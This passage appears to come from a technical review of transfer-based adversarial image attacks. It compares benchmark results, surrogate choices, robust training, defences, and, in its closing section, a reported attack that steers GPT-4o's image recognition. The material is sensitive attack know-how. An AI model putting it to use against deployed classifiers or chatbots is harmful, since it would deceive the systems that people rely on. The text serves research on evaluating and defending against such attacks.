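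*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BFA, the highest-scoring attack in the table. BFA takes its feature weights from images produced during an I-FGSM attack, then uses those weights to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen others. P2FA, from Liu and colleagues, scores about two points lower. It perturbs features directly and then looks for matching pixels. Both attacks score more than 30 points above MI-FGSM, while NAA scores less than 4 points above it.

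Neither benchmark shows whether these large leads would hold with a strong back-end. TA-Bench is older than both attacks, and Wang and colleagues deliberately left out combinations of techniques from different categories. Their default back-end, MI-FGSM, uses momentum but no augmentation. In TA-Bench, momentum alone lowered mean accuracy only from 91.58% to 87.64%, so MI-FGSM is not much harder to beat than I-FGSM.

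The newer benchmark's augmentation results give some reason for doubt. The L2T attack learns which transformations to combine as it runs, and OPS applies random perturbations along with its transformations. Excluding the surrogate, L2T averages 74.5% and OPS averages 90.4%. Both use the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with no feature loss, and both beat BFA with the same surrogate, budget and number of iterations.

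Wang and colleagues warn against comparing categories directly, because an attacker can combine a feature loss with augmentation. That combination needs testing, since BFA might add a great deal to L2T or nothing at all. NAA's result in TA-Bench shows that a large lead on a weak back-end doesn't guarantee a gain on a stronger one.

Differences in computation add further uncertainty. The newer benchmark fixes the number of iterations but not the number of gradient passes, and some attacks run many passes per iteration. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation their attacks use. P2FA perturbs the features several times before converting the result to pixels, so comparing it with a baseline given equal running time would be especially informative.

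### Why the benchmarks disagree about NAA

NAA is the strongest feature attack in TA-Bench with I-FGSM, but only slightly better than MI-FGSM in the newer benchmark. The results differ partly because the baselines differ. On the seven standard models other than the surrogate, Wang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 19.6% for I-FGSM, 34.3% for MI-FGSM and 40.4% for NAA. NAA therefore leads I-FGSM by 20.8 points and MI-FGSM by 6.1.

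The rest of the difference must come largely from how each benchmark runs NAA, not from the budget. At 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, I-FGSM succeeds 23.0% of the time in TA-Bench and 19.6% in the newer benchmark, while NAA succeeds 69.6% of the time in TA-Bench and 40.4% in the newer one. The similar I-FGSM results also make it unlikely that one set of targets is easier to fool.

TA-Bench runs NAA for 100 iterations instead of ten and chooses its layer separately for each surrogate. The extra iterations could matter, but feature attacks don't always need them. In FIA's original tests with a ResNet-152 surrogate and the same budget, FIA led MI-FGSM by 22.7 points with only ten iterations. On the three CNN targets in the newer benchmark, it leads by only 9.5 points (59.1% against 49.6%).

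A poorly chosen layer or other setting is therefore a plausible cause. In the newer benchmark, NAA fools the surrogate only 84.7% of the time, while every other attack in the table reaches at least 95%. DANAA also does much better than NAA, although it mainly changes the path along which it computes importance. If Wang and colleagues had tuned NAA as carefully as TA-Bench did, the gap between old and new feature attacks might have been smaller.

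Variance tuning shows an even clearer reversal. In the newer benchmark, adding it to MI-FGSM raises success on all twelve models other than the surrogate. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which tested 12 attacks on 18 networks, found that it lowered success on 16 of the 17 other models. Both tests used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Yu and colleagues ran 40 iterations instead of ten. They also counted only examples that fooled the surrogate, but nearly all examples did, so this can't explain the reversal. The cause might be the number of iterations, the networks' weights or the implementation.

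Yu and colleagues also found that attack rankings changed with the surrogate, the targets and the budget, and could even reverse. They proposed three measures stricter than the average success rate. The first tests an adversarial example on an ensemble that averages the logits of all the targets, the second counts how many targets the example fools, and the third counts a success only if it fools every target. Success was extremely low by these measures. They help judge how dangerous one image is to many systems, but they don't make a comparison fair if the attacks run under unequal conditions.

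### Preprocessing, model weights and image files

Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop images, but many earlier experiments only resized them or did neither. When Li and colleagues restored this preprocessing, target accuracy rose only slightly, from 86.16% to 87.79%, which means attack success fell by about an eighth. Preprocessing can also affect comparisons between attacks, since an attack that already resizes and shifts the image during optimisation should lose less effectiveness.

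The version of a network's weights also matters. Wang and colleagues point out that the current ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained models, were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust than the old ones. Attacks therefore look stronger on the old weights, so Wang and colleagues recommend using the new ones.

New weights can also change how well a network works as a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues found that training with CutMix, mixup or label smoothing often made surrogates worse. If the new weights were trained with any of these methods, switching to them makes transfer harder whether the network is the surrogate or the target. Two papers that both name "ResNet-50" as the surrogate may then report very different success rates for the same attack, so a useful report has to identify the weights.

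Another error is to test unrounded pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store. Rounding moves each value by at most half a brightness step. That is 1/32 of a 16-step budget but 1/4 of a 2-step budget, so skipping rounding should matter most for very small perturbations.

Wang and colleagues accept either PNG or JPG files, but JPG compression can remove part of the perturbation, whereas PNG changes the image only by rounding. A comparison should use one format for all attacks, and PNG isolates the effect of rounding.

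### Tuning on the targets

Researchers often choose an attack's settings by measuring success on the networks they later use as targets, which a real attacker can't do. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues tuned the attacks on 500 separate images but used the same ten target networks as in the main test. Using separate images prevents overfitting to particular photographs, but the settings can still overfit to those ten networks.

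The 15 new targets provide a partial check on whether the gains come from tuning. With I-FGSM, NAA's lead over the back-end alone falls from 18.9 points on the original targets to 14.1 on the new ones, and FIA's falls from 11.5 to 9.8, so most of the gain does not come from tuning. The new targets also include several large models that are harder to fool, so tuning may explain even less than these drops suggest.

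The strong back-end had a similar advantage, because Li and colleagues picked it from many combinations according to its results on the original ten networks. But the choice among the best combinations hardly mattered, since three forms of momentum gave mean accuracies of 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%. More augmentation usually helped, but adding either the scale-invariant method or Admix to the best combination made it slightly worse. Li and colleagues suspect that the images then became too unlike ordinary photographs.

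The combination was selected using the ordinary loss. A feature attack might work best with different or milder augmentation, especially if, like FIA and NAA, it already averages over altered copies of the image. The results show that these feature losses add little to one very good back-end, but searching for the best back-end for each loss could find a better combination.

### Equal budgets and unequal visibility

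Two attacks with the same per-pixel budget can alter an image by very different amounts, because the budget limits only the largest change. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, measured both success and visible distortion, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. They also modified existing attacks by adding a penalty for changing many pixel values by the full budget.

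The table shows some of their results. The typical change is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in brightness steps. It is estimated from the signal-to-noise ratios that Dai and colleagues report. LPIPS measures visible difference using a trained network's features, and lower values mean the images look more alike. The success rates are averages over seven targets and the surrogate.

| Attack | Success (%) | Typical change | LPIPS |
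|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0 | 9.5 | 0.155 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9 | 11.5 | 0.289 |
| MI-FGSM with penalty | 44.2 | 8.6 | 0.198 |
| DIM | 57.1 | 11.5 | 0.296 |
| OPS | 96.1 | 12.5 | 0.293 |

MI-FGSM uses more of the allowed perturbation than PGD, which supports Dong and colleagues' suggestion that momentum makes perturbations larger. But larger perturbations can't be the only reason it transfers better, because with the penalty, MI-FGSM makes smaller perturbations than PGD and still succeeds 12 points more often.

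At this fixed budget, PGD looks like the least visible of the attacks. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of 23 transfer attacks that reached the same conclusion, but object that it compares a weak attack with strong ones. When they varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255, the stronger attacks matched PGD's 32% success rate with much smaller budgets and were less visible than PGD at that rate. With a ViT-B surrogate and a success rate of about 63%, OPS with the penalty had an LPIPS of 0.042, compared with 0.156 for CAME, an attack designed to be hard to see.

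Comparing attacks at equal success or equal visibility is therefore more informative than giving them all the same budget, although automatic measures such as LPIPS are only a rough substitute for human judgement. Feature attacks still need this test, because Dai and colleagues added their penalty to seven attacks, none of which uses a feature loss. The results could differ most for TAP, whose last step increases the change in every pixel value to the full budget.

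## Transfer between convolutional networks, transformers and defended models

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture may pick a surrogate from a different family, and attacks then transfer much less well. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MI-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate fools VGG-16 57.9% of the time but the ViT only 14.5%. Its average success rate is 49.6% on the three CNN targets and 22.8% on the four transformers.

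### The gap and its direction

Testing whether transformers are harder to fool, whatever the surrogate, requires attacks in both directions. Li and colleagues ran such attacks in TA-Bench with the skip gradient method (SGM), which gives extra weight to the gradient that passes around a block. SGM can be used on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B because their blocks add their output to their input. With the strong back-end and a budget of 8/255, examples made on ResNet-50 left ViT-B with an accuracy of 48.32%, while those made on ViT-B left ResNet-50 with 30.00%.

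The table gives the average accuracy (in per cent) of the eight other targets. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Targets | ResNet-50 surrogate | ViT-B surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, Inception v3 (older CNNs) | 5.3 | 32.4 |
| EfficientNetV2-M, ConvNeXt-B (newer CNNs) | 29.0 | 35.5 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 38.7 | 25.9 |
| DeiT-B, BEiT-B, Swin-B (transformers) | 44.0 | 22.5 |

Each surrogate does better than the other against its own family, so hard targets can't explain the whole gap. But they do explain much of the difference in direction. Let $t$ be how much harder the transformers are to fool than the CNNs, and $s$ how much weaker ResNet-50 is as a surrogate than ViT-B, both in points of accuracy. The cost of crossing between families is assumed to be the same in both directions, so it cancels. The four CNNs average 17.1% under ResNet-50's examples and 33.9% under ViT-B's, which gives

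$$t + s = 44.0 - 33.9 = 10.1, \qquad t - s = 22.5 - 17.1 = 5.4$$

and therefore $t \approx 7.8$ and $s \approx 2.4$. About three quarters of the advantage of going from transformer to CNN comes from the targets and only a quarter from the surrogate. This is a rough calculation from one attack and seven targets, but it suggests caution about Li and colleagues' advice to prefer transformers as surrogates. Averaged over all nine targets, ViT-B beats ResNet-50 by only 3.2 points.

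The gap can also reverse in targeted attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50 surrogate, DeCoWA, which warps the image before each gradient computation, reaches the chosen class 19.2% of the time on the three CNNs and 30.9% on the four transformers. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, averages 22.7% and 30.1%. Visformer, a hybrid of convolution and attention, raises the transformer averages substantially, and DeCoWA succeeds against it 58.3% of the time. The plain ViT is still the hardest of the seven models, at 7.2%. VGG-16's weakness to untargeted attacks does not carry over to targeted ones.

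### Whether architecture or training causes the gap

Poor transfer between CNNs and transformers is usually attributed to their architectures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent Danger Zone* that CNNs rely on local textures and transformers on relations across the whole image, so a perturbation that exploits textures may have little effect on a transformer. A 3 by 3 convolutional filter combines nine neighbouring positions, so information from opposite sides of the image is combined only after many layers, whereas every patch in a ViT can attend to every other patch from the first block.

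*Latent Danger Zone* bases its attack on this account, training an image generator to concentrate on regions that matter to both a VGG network and a ViT. Its formal hypothesis requires only that the two networks' gradients overlap somewhere in the image, not that the networks agree on which way a pixel should change. Almost any two networks would meet this condition.

The TA-Bench results fit the architectural account only in part. MLP-Mixer behaves like a transformer in the table above, although it has no attention. It does cut the image into patches and mix information across all of them, so patches or early global mixing may matter more than attention. Examples made on ViT-B fool the newer CNNs (EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B) only 3 points less often than the older ones (VGG-19 and Inception v3), but examples made on ResNet-50 fool them 24 points less often. Although all five are CNNs,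 ResNet-50 evidently shares something with the older ones that it doesn't share with the newer ones. ConvNeXt borrows design principles from transformers, and the newer networks also use newer training recipes, so this comparison can't separate the two causes.

ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture, so comparing them tests the effect of training more cleanly. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets (in per cent) with each network as the surrogate, on the strong back-end. The self-ensemble attack uses a prediction from every block. The last row gives each network's own accuracy as the target of SGM examples from ResNet-50.

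| | ViT-B | DeiT-B | BEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, back-end alone | 32.7 | 36.6 | 33.7 |
| Surrogate, with self-ensemble | 35.9 | 18.6 | 24.7 |
| Target of ResNet-50 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 36.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training can play a crucial role. With the back-end alone, though, the three surrogates are within 4 points of each other, and part of that gap arises because no surrogate attacks itself, so their sets of targets differ slightly. The differences are large only with the self-ensemble, which depends on how well the final classifier works on the output of the early blocks. Training could greatly affect this without changing what the surrogates share with other networks. The 11-point difference between BEiT-B and the other two as targets is more direct evidence that training affects transfer between families.

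### Flat regions and random transformations

Several attacks reach transformers from a CNN surrogate without using anything specific to transformers. One of the strongest, maximin expected flatness (MEF), looks for an image that keeps a high loss even at the worst nearby point:

$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{\|u\| \le r} \; J(x' + u,\, y)$$

Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks within the budget. One is narrow, with a loss of 8 that falls to 1 a short distance away. The other is broad, with a loss of 5 that falls to 4 over the same distance. An ordinary attack aims for the narrow peak, and MEF aims for the broad one. If the target has the same peaks in slightly different places, the image at the narrow peak may have a loss of about 1 on the target, and the image at the broad peak a loss of about 4. MEF estimates the worst neighbourhoods by sampling, and saves computation by reusing gradients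 from the outer maximisation in the inner minimisation.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MEF has a published average of 77.5% and fools the ViT 68.4% of the time. Seeking flat regions doesn't explain this result by itself, because RAP also trains against a worst-case nearby perturbation but reaches only 23.8% on the ViT, and GNP penalises large gradients but reaches only 16.9%. GRA, which mainly averages gradients over sampled neighbours, reaches 46.3%. Sampling many nearby points may therefore account for much of MEF's lead, but the benchmark doesn't give every attack the same number of gradient passes.

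OPS has a higher published average success rate, 91.2%, and reaches 90.6% on the ViT. It puts transformations in front of the surrogate and adds random perturbations to the image. A network preceded by a fixed transformation is a different classifier, so OPS in effect attacks many classifiers built from one ResNet-50. Each of its ten iterations accumulates gradients over several transformed images, so OPS requires more gradient passes than MI-FGSM does in ten iterations. Wang and colleagues' tables don't list the number of passes, so it is unclear how much of the lead a baseline given the same number of passes would match.

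The next table compares success rates (in per cent) on CNNs and transformers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column is the odds of success (successes divided by failures) on the CNNs divided by the odds on the transformers. The next subsection covers DRA.

| Attack | Three CNNs | Four transformers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 3.3 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 | 3.3 |
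| DRA | 96.5 | 82.0 | 6.1 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 | 4.1 |

In percentage points, the gap between families shrinks from 27 with MI-FGSM to 4 with OPS. Some narrowing is inevitable, though, because success on the CNNs can't rise much above 98.7%. The odds ratio doesn't shrink at all, so by that measure these attacks are stronger than MI-FGSM against every target but no better at crossing between families. A fairer test of crossing would use a perturbation budget small enough that no attack comes close to 100% success.

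### Fine-tuning the surrogate

The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it. Fine-tuning minimizes the usual classification loss plus the distance between the model's gradient and the direction that makes an image more typical of its true class. An attack that moves against this direction makes the image less typical of that class, which should affect any classifier trained on similar data, whatever its architecture.

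In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DRA with MI-FGSM at 16/255 has a published average of 86.4% and fools the ViT 75.3% of the time. TA-Bench shows that this advantage depends on the back-end. The table gives average target accuracy (%) for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the DRA version.

| Back-end and budget | Ordinary ResNet-50 | DRA |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, 8/255 | 87.8 | 48.6 |
| Strong back-end, 8/255 | 35.7 | 51.1 |
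| I-FGSM, 16/255 | 77.0 | 13.4 |
| Strong back-end, 16/255 | 15.3 | 14.7 |

With the strong back-end, the DRA surrogate performs much worse than the ordinary network at 8/255 and about the same at 16/255. Augmentation slightly weakens attacks crafted on the DRA surrogate at both budgets. An attacker with a strong back-end would therefore gain little or nothing from DRA against standard targets, though it does help against robust ones.

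### Changing the gradients of a vision transformer

With a transformer as the surrogate, an attack can alter the gradient as it passes back through the attention layers. An attention layer first computes weights $A$, which determine how much each patch draws on each other patch, and then applies them to a set of patch vectors $V$. A small change in the image changes the product by

$$d(AV) = (dA)\,V + A\,(dV)$$

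The "pay no attention" method (PNA) drops the first term, the gradient through the attention weights, and treats those weights as fixed. The attack therefore ignores how its changes to the patches redirect attention. In TA-Bench, with the strong back-end and a budget of 16/255, PNA lowered average target accuracy from 13.2% to 10.3% with ViT-B as the surrogate, from 20.7% to 4.6% with DeiT-B, and from 27.7% to 10.3% with Swin-B. The dropped gradient thus seems to be specific to the surrogate, more so in some networks than in others, and the contrast between ViT-B and DeiT-B again suggests that training affects how specific it is.

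Later methods change the gradients of individual patch vectors, called tokens:

- Token gradient regularisation (TGR) scales the gradients down and removes the most extreme entries after the attention and fully connected layers, so that a few tokens can't dominate the update.
- Adaptive token tuning (ATT) adjusts the scaling layer by layer to reduce variance, drops some patches and weakens the gradient through attention.
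- LL2S exploits the redundancy of large transformers. It makes attention sparser, shuffles the attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) and adds clean and specially learned tokens, and it learns during the attack how to combine these changes.

The table gives Wang and colleagues' success rates (in per cent) with the ViT as the surrogate.

| Attack | Four CNNs | Three other transformers | Published average, 13 models |
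|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | 68.9 | 68.5 | 61.7 |
| ATT | 70.1 | 75.0 | 63.9 |
| LL2S | 84.3 | 85.8 | 75.6 |

All three methods fool CNNs about as often as they fool other transformers. VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 are easy targets for almost any surrogate, which offsets the drop in success from crossing to another family, so the similar rates don't mean that the families share everything the ViT has learned. Against ResNet-50, a harder CNN, TGR succeeds 57.9% of the time, less often than on any of the three transformers. The benchmark has no result for plain MI-FGSM on the ViT, so it ranks the methods but can't show how much each one improves on plain MI-FGSM.

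### Robust surrogates across architectures

Zhang and colleagues found that a little adversarial training makes a better surrogate, but they compared networks of one architecture and attacked mostly CNNs. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested whether the advantage holds across architecture families. The study adversarially trained 36 CNNs and ViTs with a small perturbation budget of 2/255. The transfer tests used four small surrogates (three CNNs and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger targets (seven CNNs and ViT-B), each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The attack was MIG, a momentum attack that averages the gradient over 20 brightness levels of the image, with a budget of 16/255.

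The table gives the targets' average accuracy in per cent, worked out from their results for individual pairs.

| Surrogate and target | Standard to standard | Robust to standard | Standard to robust | Robust to robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 27.3 | 22.2 | 46.7 | 9.0 |
| CNN to ViT | 52.4 | 34.7 | 54.9 | 19.3 |
| ViT to CNN | 41.1 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 23.8 |
| ViT to ViT | 33.9 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 6.9 |

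Against standard targets, adversarially training the surrogate helps the attack most where transfer is weakest. It lowers ViT-B's accuracy on examples made with CNNs by 17.7 points, compared with 5.1 points for transfer among CNNs. The robust surrogate does worse for transfer from ViT to ViT, but that result comes from a single pair of networks.

The direction effect appears here too, although differences in clean accuracy exaggerate it. ViT-B classifies 83.8% of the clean images correctly, and the seven standard CNNs average 77.5%. Measured from these baselines, CNN-made examples lower ViT-B's accuracy by 31 points, while ViT-made examples lower the CNNs' average accuracy by 36.

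Adversarial examples made on one robust network transfer especially well to other robust networks. Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training could therefore give attackers better surrogates. They explain the effect by the features the networks respond to. In attribution maps for an image of an ostrich, the head, body and legs are highlighted for a robust DenseNet, and feathers and background for a standard one. This fits the idea that robust networks share robust features, but a few such maps can't establish it.

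Two features of the design limit the result. First, the attack budget was eight times the training budget, so the robust targets faced perturbations far larger than those they were trained to withstand. Second, Awad and colleagues trained the robust networks themselves under a common protocol but took the standard ones ready-made from TensorFlow's collection. Networks trained with the same recipe may have more in common for that reason alone, apart from any effect of adversarial training.

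*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) tests the effect of training strength with better controls. Swin-B was attacked with adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their adversarial training budget. The attack budget was again 16/255, and the last column gives results with DIM's random resizing and padding added to every iteration.

| Training budget of the surrogate | MI-FGSM (%) | With resizing (%) |
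|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 |

Training the source CNN with a perturbation budget of half a brightness step more than doubles attack success on a transformer, but a budget of 8 steps loses nearly all of that gain. Zhang and colleagues described the same rise and fall, which here appears in transfer from a CNN to a transformer.

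### When resizing hurts

The last column of that table also shows that resizing, which is usually recommended, raises success by 13 points for the standard surrogate but lowers it for every robust one. In a larger test on Inception v3, ViT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, resizing raised the standard ResNet-50's average success from 44.0% to 58.6% and lowered a robust ResNet-50's from 76.0% to 65.7%. The robust surrogate still did better, but its lead shrank from 32.0 points to 7.1.

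Jiang and Chen explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Averaging gradients over many resized images reduces noise but adds bias, because the gradient of a resized image points in a somewhat different direction from that of the original. For example, if a standard surrogate's gradient has a noise variance of 4, and averaging halves it while adding a squared bias of 1, the total error falls from 4 to 3. If a robust surrogate's variance is only 0.2, the same averaging raises its error from 0.2 to 1.1.

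Jiang and Chen's measurements support the premise. They compared the gradient at each image with gradients at points up to 1/255 away. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the robust one, so the robust model's gradients have little noise to remove. Resizing mattered about four times as much as the shift that comes with padding. They still call the mechanism a candidate, and their theory assumes that resizing changes the gradient in a fixed, linear way, which their tests contradict.

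They also proposed a rule that switches resizing off when the cosine is above 0.92. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect for seven new ImageNet surrogates, but for only three of seven on CIFAR-100, where the effects were tiny. Computing the cosine has no measurable benefit for an attacker who knows how the surrogate was trained.

The result may explain a puzzling finding in TA-Bench. Switching from I-FGSM to the strong back-end, which includes random resizing, lowered target accuracy by 52 points for the ordinary ResNet-50 but by only 4.5 points for the adversarially trained one, and raised it by 2.6 points for DRA. The back-end also adds noise, shifts, dropped patches and momentum, so resizing is only one possible cause.

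Absolute success rates in this work depend on the software library used. The same nominal attack from the robust ResNet-50 on Swin-B succeeded 68.6% of the time in one library and 42.2% in another, because the libraries differ in step size, number of iterations and preprocessing. Jiang and Chen therefore compare results only within the same library.

### Defended targets

The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent on the five defences in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. AT is the adversarially trained network and RS is randomised smoothing. The other three are purifiers, which clean the image before the network classifies it. DiffPure does this by adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model. The surrogate is the ViT for LL2S and ResNet-50 for the other attacks.

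| Attack | AT | RS | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 41.2 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| LL2S | 44.5 | 40.8 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 57.4 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

The AT column needs a correction for the images that the network misclassifies even when clean. The benchmark's tables don't give this clean error, but the lowest score of any untargeted attack is 38.4%, and an error of about that size would be normal. Awad and colleagues' own adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassifies 39.4% of clean ImageNet images. If $e$ is the clean error and the attack leaves those images misclassified, a measured rate $s$ corresponds to a true rate of

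$$\frac{s - e}{1 - e}$$

With $e = 38.4\%$, success on the AT network falls to about 4% for MI-FGSM, 15% for MEF, 37% for OPS and 53% for DRA. DRA leads here, whereas OPS leads on the purifiers, which suggests that the two kinds of defence fail for different reasons. A purifier has to remove the perturbation, and a perturbation that survives many random transformations is hard to remove. A robust classifier ignores faint patterns, so the attack has to change something the classifier uses, which DRA's fine-tuning aims to do.

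TA-Bench avoids most of the ambiguity about clean errors by using images that its main targets classify correctly. It includes three strong adversarially trained networks (a ConvNeXt-B and two transformers), which still classify 96.3% of the images correctly under I-FGSM at 8/255. The strong back-end lowers this only to 94.7%, although it lowers the accuracy of standard targets by 49 points. The largest drop, to 86.4%, comes from using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. TA-Bench's budget is half that of the newer benchmark, and its adversarially trained targets are probably more robust, so DRA's success on the newer benchmark may not extend to them.

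OPS is the exception to the near-zero success of targeted attacks on the AT network. It scores 45.2% there and 36.3% on randomised smoothing (RS), where no other attack exceeds 0.4%. These figures look suspicious because the same OPS examples reach the chosen class on only 19.7% of images for VGG-16 and 13.0% for the ViT, so the defended networks would have to be much more vulnerable to targeted attacks than the undefended ones. The OPS results on the five defences also resemble those of a moderately strong untargeted attack such as AITL, which scores 45.8% on AT and 36.9% on RS when any wrong class counts. The OPS figures for the defended models may include every misclassification. Alternatively, OPS may create large, visible patterns of the target class, to which robust networks respond more than standard ones. Until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence that targeted attacks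 can beat these defences.

### Vision-language models

Chatbots that accept images differ even more from the surrogates in these experiments, because they answer in free text instead of choosing from a list of classes. Many of them process images with an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. This training places images and text in a shared space, and Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between vision-language models to this space. Some attacks change only the image, while others, such as VLATTACK, search for changes to the image and the text together.

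Liu and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o, which used surrogates of this kind, succeeded 86% of the time on average, far above the 41.5% that L2T, the strongest targeted attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, achieves against the ViT with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The GPT-4o attack had advantages, since it used twelve surrogates, aimed for five common objects and counted any mention of the target as a success. Still, the comparison fits the evidence from classifiers that a surrogate with similar training can matter as much as one with a similar architecture. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer chatbots may respond differently.

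Surrogates of this type also seem to have noisy gradients. Jiang and Chen measured an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between gradients at neighbouring points for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This is within the range of standard classifiers, so by their rule, random resizing should help an attack that uses CLIP as its surrogate.
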